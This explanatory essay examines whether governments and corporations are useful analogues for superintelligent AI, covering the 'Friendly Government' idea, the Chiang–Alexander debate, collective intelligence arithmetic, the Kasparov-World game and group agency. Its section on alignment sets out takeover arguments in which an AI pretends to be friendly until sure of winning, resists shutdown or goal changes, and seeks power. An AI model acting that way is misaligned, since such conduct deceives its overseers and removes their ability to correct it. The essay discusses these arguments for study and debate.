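# Governments and corporations as analogues of superintelligent AI: the "Friendly Government" problem and its limits

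## The comparison and the conclusions drawn from it

Governments and corporations can raise armies, build railways and carry out plans over a century, which no individual can do. Their aims often differ from those of the people they affect. Philosophers and scientists have long described them as artificial creatures, and in the last two decades people debating artificial intelligence (AI) have used them as a model for a machine far more capable than its makers. Some take comfort from the comparison because humanity has long survived alongside states and firms. Others see mostly wars and famines in the same history. Still others think the comparison fails whatever that history shows, because every state and firm depends on people to run it.

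### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program does not qualify, because the definition also covers planning, persuasion, engineering and research. People disagree about whether anyone can build such a system. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, says nobody knows how, or even whether it is possible, while the laboratories that are trying expect their models to help work it out. The comparison with institutions does not depend on the answer, since it concerns what people should expect if somebody succeeds.

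Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend or what humanity intends, and these can differ. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with the interests of everyone it affects. Older writing calls the goal "Friendly AI", a term the physicist Max Tegmark still used in *Friendly AI* (2017) to explain why the problem grows with the machine's ability. With weak machines, he writes, human goals prevail in the end, and the only question is how much trouble the machines cause before people solve the alignment problem. With a superintelligence, the machine's goals prevail, because intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals.

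*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out in five steps the standard reasoning for why a system's goals would be wrong and why a small error would matter. The reasoning starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the system satisfies the letter of a goal in a way its author did not want.

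The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give a reason to seek power, resources and self-preservation. A machine cannot make paperclips or cure malaria once it stops running, so either goal gives it a reason to keep running and to stop anyone from changing the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of the argument, put it bluntly in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted on Econlib (2016), saying that a paperclip-maximiser does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Such a machine would also have reason to convince its programmers that it was friendly until it was almost sure of winning.

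The remaining steps concern speed and power. A system that can improve its own intelligence may also get better at improving itself, and so quickly surpass human intelligence. If its makers notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to switch it off or change its goal, it has reason to resist. If it is a superintelligence by then, it can probably anticipate whatever they try. Bostrom calls the resulting position a "decisive strategic advantage". *Machine Smart*, a review of his book *Superintelligence* in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his further claim that there is no special reason to expect benign intentions from whatever holds this advantage.

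Some of these steps are better supported than others. Every bonus scheme that rewards salespeople for the wrong thing has a badly stated goal, and few people doubt that some machines will have badly stated goals too. The rapid climb to superintelligence is much more contestable. It also has no obvious counterpart in the history of states and firms, which affects everything writers later try to infer from that history.

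### The Friendly Government problem

Political thinkers have long faced a similar problem, which is how to set up a government, or another institution stronger than any individual, so that it reliably serves the people under it. The founders write a constitution or charter and hand over power. The institution then does what the rules reward, which may not be what the founders intended, and anyone who wants to correct it has to overcome something stronger than themselves. The distinction between direct and social alignment applies here too. A secret police that carries out a dictator's every wish has perfect direct alignment but poor social alignment.

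"Friendly Government problem" is a descriptive label modelled on "Friendly AI", not an established term with a known inventor. A close early statement of the idea in writing about AI is *Do we need Friendly AI?*, a November 2009 blog post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies. The post argues that humanity already knows what it is like to build a giant, powerful decision-making system that takes over the world, because it has built governments. According to the post, the founders of the United States wanted a machine that would promote the general welfare, but they built one that maximises votes, assuming it would do what they wanted. The post treats this as exactly the same blunder as building a machine to maximise paperclips.

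The post also argues that an organisation need not share the properties of its members. It responds to a newspaper column by Peggy Noonan, who blamed bad government on officials who do not care. The blogger answers that the officials do care, but that the structure in which they interact still produces an uncaring bureaucracy.

The post concludes that the trouble with both machines is incompetence, and that engineers should build AI that understands what people want and confines itself to matters it understands. One commenter raised an objection that has held up well: nobody could tell whether a machine cleverer than its testers had really understood them, since it might behave differently under test. The post's claim about governments rests on little more than one columnist's exasperation. The strength of the parallel depends on how far the pursuit of votes departs from the general welfare,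 and the post gives no evidence of this.

### From Hobbes to the shoggoth

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an "artificial man" that people make for their own protection, with the sovereign as its soul. Three centuries later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described bureaus, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that people who hand their decisions to such organizations or to computers will get right answers only if they ask the right questions.

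The modern version of the comparison took shape between 2009 and 2013. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, applied a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent to corporations and found that they meet it. Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. He worried more about corporations because they already exist, have no fixed lifespan, and help shape the laws meant to restrain them. He expected them to subjugate people rather than wipe them out, much as farmers keep chickens and dairy cows, but he thought people could still avoid subjugation.

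On LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, contributors returned to the comparison several times in these years. *The UFAI among us* ("unfriendly AI") told readers that they probably already belonged to an artificial intelligence made of people, namely a corporation. In a later short blog post, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, Maly (2013) took up a thought experiment in which humans press a button whenever a machine gives a right answer, and the machine eventually kills them all and sets up something that presses the button faster. Maly suggested that the pursuit of profit had long been close to human good without being the same thing, and that firms had at some point become strong enough for the difference to show. He called this a hasty sketch that needed about a million caveats.

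In the most widely read essay to make the comparison, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that technologists who fear a ruthless superintelligence are describing their own companies. When large language models arrived, the political scientist Henry Farrell, with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, extended the comparison to them. They started from an internet meme that draws a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, behind a smiling mask. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) replies that people have lived among shoggoths for two centuries, in the form of the market system, bureaucracy and democracy. He argues that each condenses more knowledge than any one mind can hold and can do people great harm without taking them into account.

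These writers use similar slogans but disagree about whether the things they compare are agents. Kuipers says that corporations are intelligent agents with goals and plans. Farrell says that neither markets nor language models are intelligent or able to choose anything, and likens people who see a mind in them to people who see a spirit moving the pointer on a Ouija board. Kuipers is comparing two kinds of agent and Farrell two kinds of impersonal process, so an argument that works for one comparison may fail for the other.

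### Four conclusions

Writers have drawn at least four different morals from all this, often in the same essay and without separating them.

One conclusion is that institutions are the real danger, and that people who worry about superintelligence are worrying about the wrong thing. Kuipers holds this view, and Maly leans towards it when he contrasts the danger we fear with the one we face. Chiang wants readers to stop worrying about Google's DeepMind research division and start worrying that nobody can run an online business without Google's services.

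A related but stronger view is that talk about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future as well. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from real harms. They find the causal claims poorly supported. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm, and more funding could in principle pay for work on both present and future harms. Chiang rejects the idea that the warnings are a ploy, because if they were, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing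 the loudest ones, and he was complacent about AI.

A second conclusion, nearly the opposite of the first, is that AI will be manageable because institutions were. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has made the best-known argument of this kind, based on the record of corporations. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* goes further and predicts that a world of machine-run corporations would differ little from today's, except that goods would be cheaper and people would have more leisure.

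It is hard to argue both that the record of states and firms should reassure us about superintelligent AI and that these institutions are the real danger. If they are slowly subjugating humanity, their record is a poor reason to relax about something stronger, and it is strange to call them the real danger if their record is reassuring.

Another conclusion is that political theory and law offer tools that AI developers could use. In about 2012, a LessWrong commenter, youwouldntknowme, described corporations as superhuman agents that people had created and that had come to control people's behaviour, and asked whether they held any lesson about how to harness powerful AIs safely. Others have since matched constitutional devices such as the separation of powers with particular AI safeguards. This use of the comparison requires only some cases in which a restraint worked and an explanation of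 why, so it does not depend on an optimistic or pessimistic view of institutions.

The last moral is that fear of AI is displaced fear of capitalism. Chiang gives the fullest statement of this view. In a later interview, which University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes, he extended it to most anxieties about technology, which he thinks are best understood as anxieties about how capitalism will use it. Farrell similarly remarks that fantasies of a machine uprising reveal more about their authors than about the world's real problems.

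### Chiang and Alexander

Chiang's essay starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and turns the whole Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang asks why anyone finds this plausible, since superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems no human can follow. He says technologists instead imagine something that pursues a single goal, grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and accepts no outside control, as every start-up would like to do.

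Chiang also makes an argument about insight, which psychologists define as recognising one's own condition. The strawberry-picking AI can solve problems that no human could, yet it never steps back to ask whether its current course of action is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Chiang found this odd until he noticed that corporations behave the same way. The people in charge are capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He concludes that the doomsayers' fears are sincere and reflect their own inability to see moderation as a virtue, so that Silicon Valley has made "a devil in their own image".

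The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within weeks in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts the resemblance, placing corporations and future AIs in a wider class of non-human optimisers that includes evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness, and politics, which optimises for electability. But he objects to how Chiang uses it. He compares Chiang's argument to listing the ways a fusion power plant would resemble a star, declaring that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. The resemblance is real, but the conclusion does not follow, and if anything the existence of stars is encouraging for fusion engineers.

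Alexander separately objects that almost any belief can be diagnosed as projection. The physicists who believed in nuclear chain reactions were also living through a chain of events in which a discovery led to a letter to the President, then a weapons project, then the destruction of two cities, yet nobody concludes that nuclear chain reactions are imaginary. Alexander also disputes the facts. The theory of AI risk came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and Silicon Valley took it up afterwards. Even if the theory had come from Silicon Valley, that would not show whether it is true, just as the bad behaviour of Hollywood celebrities who campaign on global warming has no bearing on the effects of carbon dioxide.

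Alexander is right about the logic. Where a belief came from is a separate question from whether it is true, and Chiang moves from the first to the second without an argument. Several of Alexander's readers defended the essay by saying that its real subject was capitalism and that AI was only a way to discuss it. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, but Chiang also states that the fears about AI do not reflect a real threat, and nothing he reports about Uber's car loans or Facebook's advertising supports that claim.

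Other readers complained that Alexander had refuted the reasoning without showing that AI is dangerous. He replied in the comments that he would answer an argument about AI itself when Chiang made one, although Chiang had already made two brief ones.

The first, that a superintelligence could take almost any form, is a weak argument for calm. One of Alexander's commenters noted that if the possible forms vary that much, it takes a lack of imagination to suppose that most of them are safe to live beside. The reasoning behind instrumental convergence applies even to the harmless mathematician, which could prove more theorems with more computing power and has no reason of its own to avoid using people's atoms to build the computer.

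The argument from insight is better, and it overlaps with the Foresight post's complaint that a machine able to take over the world should be able to understand human motives. Alexander replies in passing that understanding something doesn't entail caring about it. Facebook consists of people who know that others value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This reply is strong because Chiang had already supplied it himself. He says corporations are full of people capable of insight but act without it because nothing rewards them for using it. If a firm can fail to use the insight it has, so can a machine.

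### What a resemblance has to share

The argument from analogy is that a superintelligence would share some feature with institutions, so we should expect the same outcome that institutions have had. The analogy supports this conclusion only if the feature produced the outcome in institutions and nothing about a superintelligence would prevent it from doing so again. Resemblances that play no part in producing the outcome add no support, however many there are.

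Alexander's comparison of stars with fusion plants is more instructive than his argument required. Both work by fusing light nuclei, so stars are excellent evidence that fusion releases energy. But they are no evidence that engineers can contain it, because a star's own gravity holds it together and a power plant has to use something else. An analogy can therefore support one conclusion without supporting another. The same may hold for comparisons between institutions and AI. A profit-seeking firm is harmful because it pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the two diverge. A machine could well have the same flaw but might lack whatever has kept firms within bounds.

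The LessWrong thread contains a failure of this kind. *The UFAI among us* claims that corporations have come to value loyalty, status and independence much as people do, despite having quite different bodies and needs. It infers that competition predictably produces such values at a certain level of intelligence, and that they are a guide to the values other AIs will start out with. Commenters offered a simpler explanation, which is that people build and staff corporations, and corporations want money because people do. One wrote that if the founders had wanted cheese, the corporation would want cheese. If that is right, corporations get these values from the people in them, and the resemblance is not evidence about the values of a machine with no people in it.

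This test matters most for the claim that AI will be manageable because institutions were. Anyone who makes that claim has to identify what kept institutions manageable and show that it would also work on a superintelligence. Anyone who wants to borrow tools from political theory has to show the same for each tool. The test largely doesn't apply to the claim that institutions are the real danger, since evidence about firms and states can support that claim directly. But that claim also needs a separate reason to think the danger from AI is small, which the comparison cannot supply. Displaced fear could accurately explain Silicon Valley's psychology even if AI were dangerous.

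### The missing governments and religions

If the mechanism is the single-minded pursuit of a proxy for human good, it should appear in large organisations of every kind. Yet Maly and Chiang write only about firms, and Chiang's essay presents government as the remedy, since corporations lack insight and so need its oversight. In the thread under *The UFAI among us*, Yudkowsky found it amusing that people of a certain political bent call corporations superintelligences but never think to say the same of governments and religions. He suspected them of using a neglected catastrophic risk to support one side of a political dispute that already involved millions of people.

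The replies were mixed. One participant said that critics naturally attend to whatever affects their lives, and that the biggest companies seemed more powerful than some large governments. Another thought that corporations have legal personality and governments lack it, though a government can own property and appear in court much as a firm can. A third conceded that such critics probably trust governments too much. There was also a worry from the other side that the term "unfriendly AI" may soon cover every human group and explain nothing, if it applies to ancient Egypt because it covered the desert with tombs and to the Aztec state because it fought wars to capture victims for sacrifice.

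The complaint is fair to only some of these writers. Kuipers includes governments, churches and unions among his artificial creatures, although his examples are nearly all companies. Farrell lists democracy itself among the monsters, and the Foresight post is entirely about government. Where the complaint does apply, it exposes a political bias and also changes which organisations should serve as evidence. In reply to Grace's use of the corporate record, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the governments of the United States and China are far larger and more powerful than any company on Earth. Anyone who wants to learn from the most powerful organisations people have built would have to start with states.

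## Are governments and corporations superintelligent?

The United States government can do many things that no person can, but much of its power comes from taxes, soldiers and officials who follow orders. Whether an institution is superintelligent depends on how well it thinks, which means how well it plans, predicts, invents and decides compared with the best individual at each task. Institutions far surpass any person at some kinds of mental work but are no better, or even worse, at others.

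### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. He means something like the gap between people and other animals, according to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading group notes on his chapter.

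No institution is a speed superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI risk, points out that no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Most organisations are slower than their members. Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but then the company is reacting at the speed of one person. The organisation's own intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which might have taken months or years to develop.

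On quality of intelligence, AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This has not been tested, and a sensible research institute would try to hire Einstein instead, but that would give it no ability beyond his.

Corporations resemble collective superintelligence more than the other kinds. A firm can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because the work divides into pieces small enough for one person to handle each. Whether this makes the firm a collective superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Bostrom sets the threshold well above any group that exists today, which rules out current firms and states, though he allows that modern humanity might come close by the standards of the Pleistocene. The plainer definition, based on performance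 across nearly all cognitive tasks, leaves the question open, because the answer depends on how many tasks can be divided up as smartphone design can.

One reader of the AISafety.info article objected that an organisation can be more than many people working in parallel. The reader suggested that people interacting in a clever enough structure could emulate a single greater mind, with depth or even speed that no member has. Greater depth seems possible in principle, since brains are intelligent even though individual neurons are not. Greater speed is harder to believe in, because when each step of a task needs the result of the previous step, a chain of people cannot go faster than one person.

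### Arbital's comparison

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, assesses whether corporations fully possess each of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous.

Governments and corporations can reason across unrelated fields, understand their strategic position in the real world, and model people well enough to deceive them, simply because their staff are human. They are strongly superhuman at work that can be split among many employees. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. According to Arbital, their ability at work that can't be split ranges from below human level to that of a very able person. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to beat the world Go champion in 2010, it would have played little better than its own strongest player and lost.

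A superintelligence could also be harder to predict than a corporation. It might use strategies that no human has ever thought of, so nobody could list its options in advance, let alone block them. People devise a corporation's plans, so other people can usually anticipate them, unless the firm's researchers know something about their field that outsiders don't.

Arbital also applies two tests of efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to people if they cannot find predictable errors in its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if they cannot see a better way for it to achieve its goals. The share prices of large companies roughly pass the first test. The companies themselves do not, and their share prices often fall after they do something stupid. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes the opposite case, where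 the price jumps because a company fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many traders had recognised for years. The mistake had persisted because the traders had no way to profit from correcting it.

The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. That test is too strict, because a system could far exceed the best humans and still fail it. The same commenter grants that chess programs far stronger than any human can still make moves that look like mistakes and are mistakes. Arbital's observations about business strategy are more relevant. It says that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executives. Arbital offers no measurements of this, but the Go example gives reason to expect it.

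AI Impacts, a research group, lists seven studies in which groups usually did better than individuals, though the studies are mostly old and the groups were small. In Shaw's 1932 experiment, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone, partly because members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at games like twenty questions, but that four people did no better than two. Thorndike's groups in 1938 did better than individuals at solving crosswords, but not at making them. We can't tell from these studies how a company of 100,000 people compares with its most capable employee, though the crossword result is a hint that invention may be harder to divide among people than problem-solving.

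The entry ends by listing things a machine might do that a company cannot. The machine could rewrite its own algorithms and carry out sequential steps of thought much faster. It could enlarge a single mind, whereas a company has to hire more people, who must then talk to each other. It could also add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. These predictions about a hypothetical machine need separate evidence.

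### How a firm combines minds

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains the unevenness by looking at how a company gets better thinking from many people. One way is specialisation. A rocket company employs specialists in engines, aerodynamics, structures and avionics, who together design a rocket that none of them could design alone. The team knows more subjects than any person could, but on each subject it is only as good as its specialist. Miles calls this superhumanly broad intelligence and distinguishes it from superhumanly high intelligence.

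Parallel work makes a firm faster, within limits. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each. They cannot divide a simulation of a thousand seconds in the same way, because simulating the hundredth second requires the result of the ninety-ninth. Miles borrows two terms from computer networking to describe this. Throughput is how much work gets done in a given time, and latency is how long a single piece of work takes from start to finish. A disk sent by post has high throughput, since it holds a vast amount of data, but it also has very high latency. Firms similarly combine high throughput with high latency. He thinks their slow reactions do a lot to make them controllable, because governments, though also slow, can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

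Some tasks, such as thinking of a strategy, cannot be divided among people, but a firm can still ask everyone for a suggestion and use the best one.

### The arithmetic of the best idea

Miles models the quality of one person's idea as a draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If N people each propose an idea independently, the chance that every idea falls below some level x is the chance that one does, raised to the power N. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density, the expected best idea, in standard deviations above the mean, is

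$$E_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

For large N this grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N, which is extremely slow.

| People proposing ideas | Best idea, standard deviations above the mean | Quality, with a perfect judge | Quality, with a mediocre judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 131 | 115 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 165 | 132 |
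| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 197 | 149 |
| 7 billion | 6.4 | 228 | 164 |

(The figures Miles reads off his own simulation are lower, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. They fit a standard deviation of 10 or 11 better than the 20 he states, but they flatten out in the same way.)

Increasing a group from one person to a thousand raises the expected quality of its best idea by 3.2 standard deviations, but going from a thousand to a million adds only another 1.6. An idea ten standard deviations above the mean would take about 10²³ people, so no committee could match a machine whose ordinary ideas were that good.

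People's ideas also overlap, since they read the same books and go to the same meetings. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the gain is multiplied by √0.5, so a thousand people do about as well as fifty or sixty independent ones.

A more serious problem, covered in the last column of the table, is that somebody has to recognise the best idea. Suppose the person choosing rates each idea, and the ratings have a correlation r with true quality. Picking the top-rated idea then yields only r times the full gain. With r = 0.5, a million people do slightly worse than a hundred people with a perfect judge. With r = 0, picking the top-rated idea is no better than picking at random.

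Miles illustrates this with move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One commentator at first thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake, and a Go-playing company would almost certainly have rejected it even if an employee had suggested it. A firm can sometimes make up for poor judgement by testing its designs, since anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but such testing is expensive.

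Assuming that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare, may understate the advantage of large groups. In fields where a few ideas are worth thousands of times more than the typical one, the best of a million ideas could be much better than the best of a thousand, though the group would still need a good judge to identify it.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anybody who wanted to join the other side. According to *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), the players made one move a day, and the World Team chose its moves by vote, with four experts aged 14 to 19 each recommending a move. Microsoft, which ran the event, counted more than 50,000 voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

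Arbital cites Kasparov's win as evidence that a crowd does not add up to a superhuman strategist. In *Kasparov versus the world*, Nielsen thinks the same game shows how much better a group can play than its individual members. Kasparov said he put more energy into it than into any other game of his career and often could not tell who was winning. Nobody on the World team was his equal, and on one move 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves.

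Nielsen credits coordination, and above all Irina Krush, one of the young advisers. She collected the best analysis from the public forum and from strong players elsewhere, and published it as a tree of moves and replies, so people did not waste time on lines others had already refuted. The team played every move she recommended from the 10th to the 50th. An earlier crowd without such organisation had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov, a former champion.

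Some of Nielsen's readers had voted in the game, and they were less impressed by the crowd. By the 18th move, one of them knew whose advice the voters would follow and had stopped reading the other advisers. Another, a strong player, pointed out that allowing a day per move removes much of a champion's advantage, since everyone can consult books and try out moves on a board. Under those rules, he would have backed three grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov, even if each was clearly weaker than him. If he is right, a handful of experts did most of the analysis and the rest of the 50,000 mainly followed them. Kasparov also had advisers and a computer, so the game was not purely one mind against many.

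The way the World lost fits the arithmetic of the best idea rather well, because somebody proposed a good enough move and the voters did not recognise it. At move 54 Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated of the four advisers, recommended a queen move that exhaustive computer analysis later confirmed would have held the draw. The team played Krush's pawn move instead and lost.

Later crowds have done no better than draw against a reigning or former world champion. Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 people in 2024, as Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The following year, 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a six-and-a-half-week game, according to Michigan Public (2025). Carlsen told TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, that the crowd had played very sound chess but perhaps not chosen the most enterprising options.

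A well-organised crowd plays chess far better than its typical member, as Nielsen says, but not better than the best human, as Arbital says. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, two years before 50,000 people playing together failed to beat him. But chess offers little scope for specialisation, so groups perform close to their worst at it. Their results in chess do not imply that Boeing is no better at designing aircraft than its best engineer.

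### Do organisations improve their own intelligence?

The usual argument for expecting an agent to become superintelligent quickly does not depend on the agent being software. If the argument is right, it should also apply to organisations.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post, argues that companies already work at raising their own intelligence. They hire analysts, buy software and computing power, and sometimes pay for AI research. The post counts a firm's computers as part of the firm, and it suggests that many companies are above human level. By this reasoning, anyone who fears an unfriendly machine on these grounds should also worry about unfriendly organisations now.

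Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute devoted to AI risk, had told the author that organisations lack versatility. They are better than most people at things like digging oil wells, but they are not usually the best at music, proving theorems or writing novels. Skull size also limits their members' brains, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The author replied that an organisation needs only the skills its goals call for, and that it can own the warehouse. Someone added in the later discussion that an organisation can hire a flute-player if it needs one. Hiring is a good way to widen an organisation's range of skills, but it doesn't raise any skill above the best human level, because the organisation gets a good flute-player rather than one better than every flute-player alive.

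Other commenters accepted that organisations improve themselves and asked how far the process could go. A firm can change its staff, structure and software, but it cannot redesign its employees' brains. One commenter cited work by the physicist Geoffrey West to argue that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns. Someone replied that organisations rule the world anyway. This is a fair point about power, and it implies that something well short of superintelligence can still dominate individuals.

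Science is probably the largest organised attempt to increase what humanity can do by thinking. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of significant advances with the number of scientists, and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, since scientists cannot read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Others thought the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, said each experiment in the field had to be much harder than the one before. The commenter had not published his data, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

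If poor communication slows science down, AI systems that share memories directly could avoid the problem, but they will face the same difficulty as human scientists if the discoveries themselves keep getting harder.

The dispute is over how much each improvement contributes to the next. If each improvement makes possible another one k times as large, the total gain is limited when k is below 1 (at 0.5, it is twice the first gain) and unlimited when k is 1 or above. The time each round takes also matters. One participant remarked that modern humanity might as well be a Singularity compared with hunter-gatherers, but that improvement took thousands of years. Firms reorganise over months and train people over years. A machine that could rewrite and test its own code might finish a round much sooner, though this alone would not push k above 1. AI laboratories now use their models in their own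 research, so firms and machines are no longer entirely separate cases.

### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

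METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The figures are also for tasks that models complete only half the time, a success rate well below what most employers would accept. Sixteen hours is two working days, while developing an airliner takes thousands of engineers several years. Large organisations can still complete far longer projects than any METR has measured in a model.

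A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how fast the model does it. A model's thinking speeds up by much less than its components do, because it performs an enormous number of operations for every word it produces. So the figure that Grace's notes give from Bostrom, that electronic components run ten million times faster than neurons, does not establish how fast a model thinks.

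A clearer difference is that AI models can be copied. A company that wants another thousand engineers has to find and train them, whereas a laboratory with enough computers can start another thousand instances of a model. Arbital expects the copies to cooperate perfectly, but this is less certain. In the discussion under *Intelligence explosion in organizations*, one commenter imagined taking over the world with thousands of copies of his own mind. Another replied that the copies would soon diverge once they ran on different machines, and that coordinating them would be only marginally easier than coordinating thousands of strangers.

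## Do governments and corporations have goals of their own?

A thousand copies of one mind might not act as a single agent, and the same doubt applies equally to a company with a thousand employees. "Microsoft wants higher profits" may only be shorthand for what its executives and shareholders want. This matters because the argument that a superintelligence would resist correction assumes that it has a goal to protect. If governments and corporations have no goals of their own, their history is poor evidence about how something with goals would behave.

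### Agents, processes and crowds

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. List, a philosopher, thinks firms, courts, churches and whole states can meet these conditions. He calls them group agents, meaning organisations that form judgments and act on aims that can differ from those of their members.

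His case for taking this literally has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot explain what some organisations do without ascribing goals to them. Economists, for example, treat a firm as a profit-maximiser, and theorists of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two players. The second is that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property, as we do with gravity.

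The weak point in the first premise is the claim that we cannot explain an organisation's behaviour without referring to its goals, in the way that physicists cannot explain falling objects without gravity. Economists often explain a firm's decisions by its managers' pay, careers and rivalries, without mentioning the firm's own goals. So the premise may hold for some organisations and fail for others.

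It clearly fails for pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, since nobody would learn anything by ascribing a goal to them as a group. List also excludes workers on strike, who share an intention but still decide individually whether to strike.

Markets are harder to classify. A market is an optimisation process, like evolution, and nothing in it represents a goal for the market as a whole. When wheat is scarce, its price rises and farmers plant more, though nobody planned this. If a government bans a profitable drug, chemists may soon sell a legal substitute. This resembles an agent getting round an obstacle, but each seller acted for his own reasons. In practice, this means that a market, unlike a company, has no plans it could hide from a regulator.

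### How a group can hold a view that most of its members reject

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit give a second argument for group agents, based on a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build it if, and only if, demand will rise (p) and loans will be cheap (q).

| Director | Demand will rise (p) | Loans will be cheap (q) | Both, so build (p and q) |
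|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every director's views are consistent, but the board votes by majority to accept p, accept q, and reject "p and q", so its positions contradict each other.

The board could avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether demand will rise and whether loans will be cheap, and building the factory if both pass. It would then build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. With three conditions, it could build one that all three directors oppose. If each director doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, although nobody believes that all three hold. The board could instead vote only on whether to build. It would then turn the factory down, although a majority accepts each condition.

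Few boards adopt formal rules of this kind, but they can reach the same position over time. The directors might tell investors in January that demand will rise and agree in March that loans will be cheap. When they consider the factory in June, they have to approve it or take back something the company has already said.

No voting rule solves the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit discuss a theorem they proved in 2002. According to the theorem, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments if it must accept any consistent opinions the members might hold, count all members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. A group that insists on consistency therefore has to settle some questions based on its other answers instead of what its members think.

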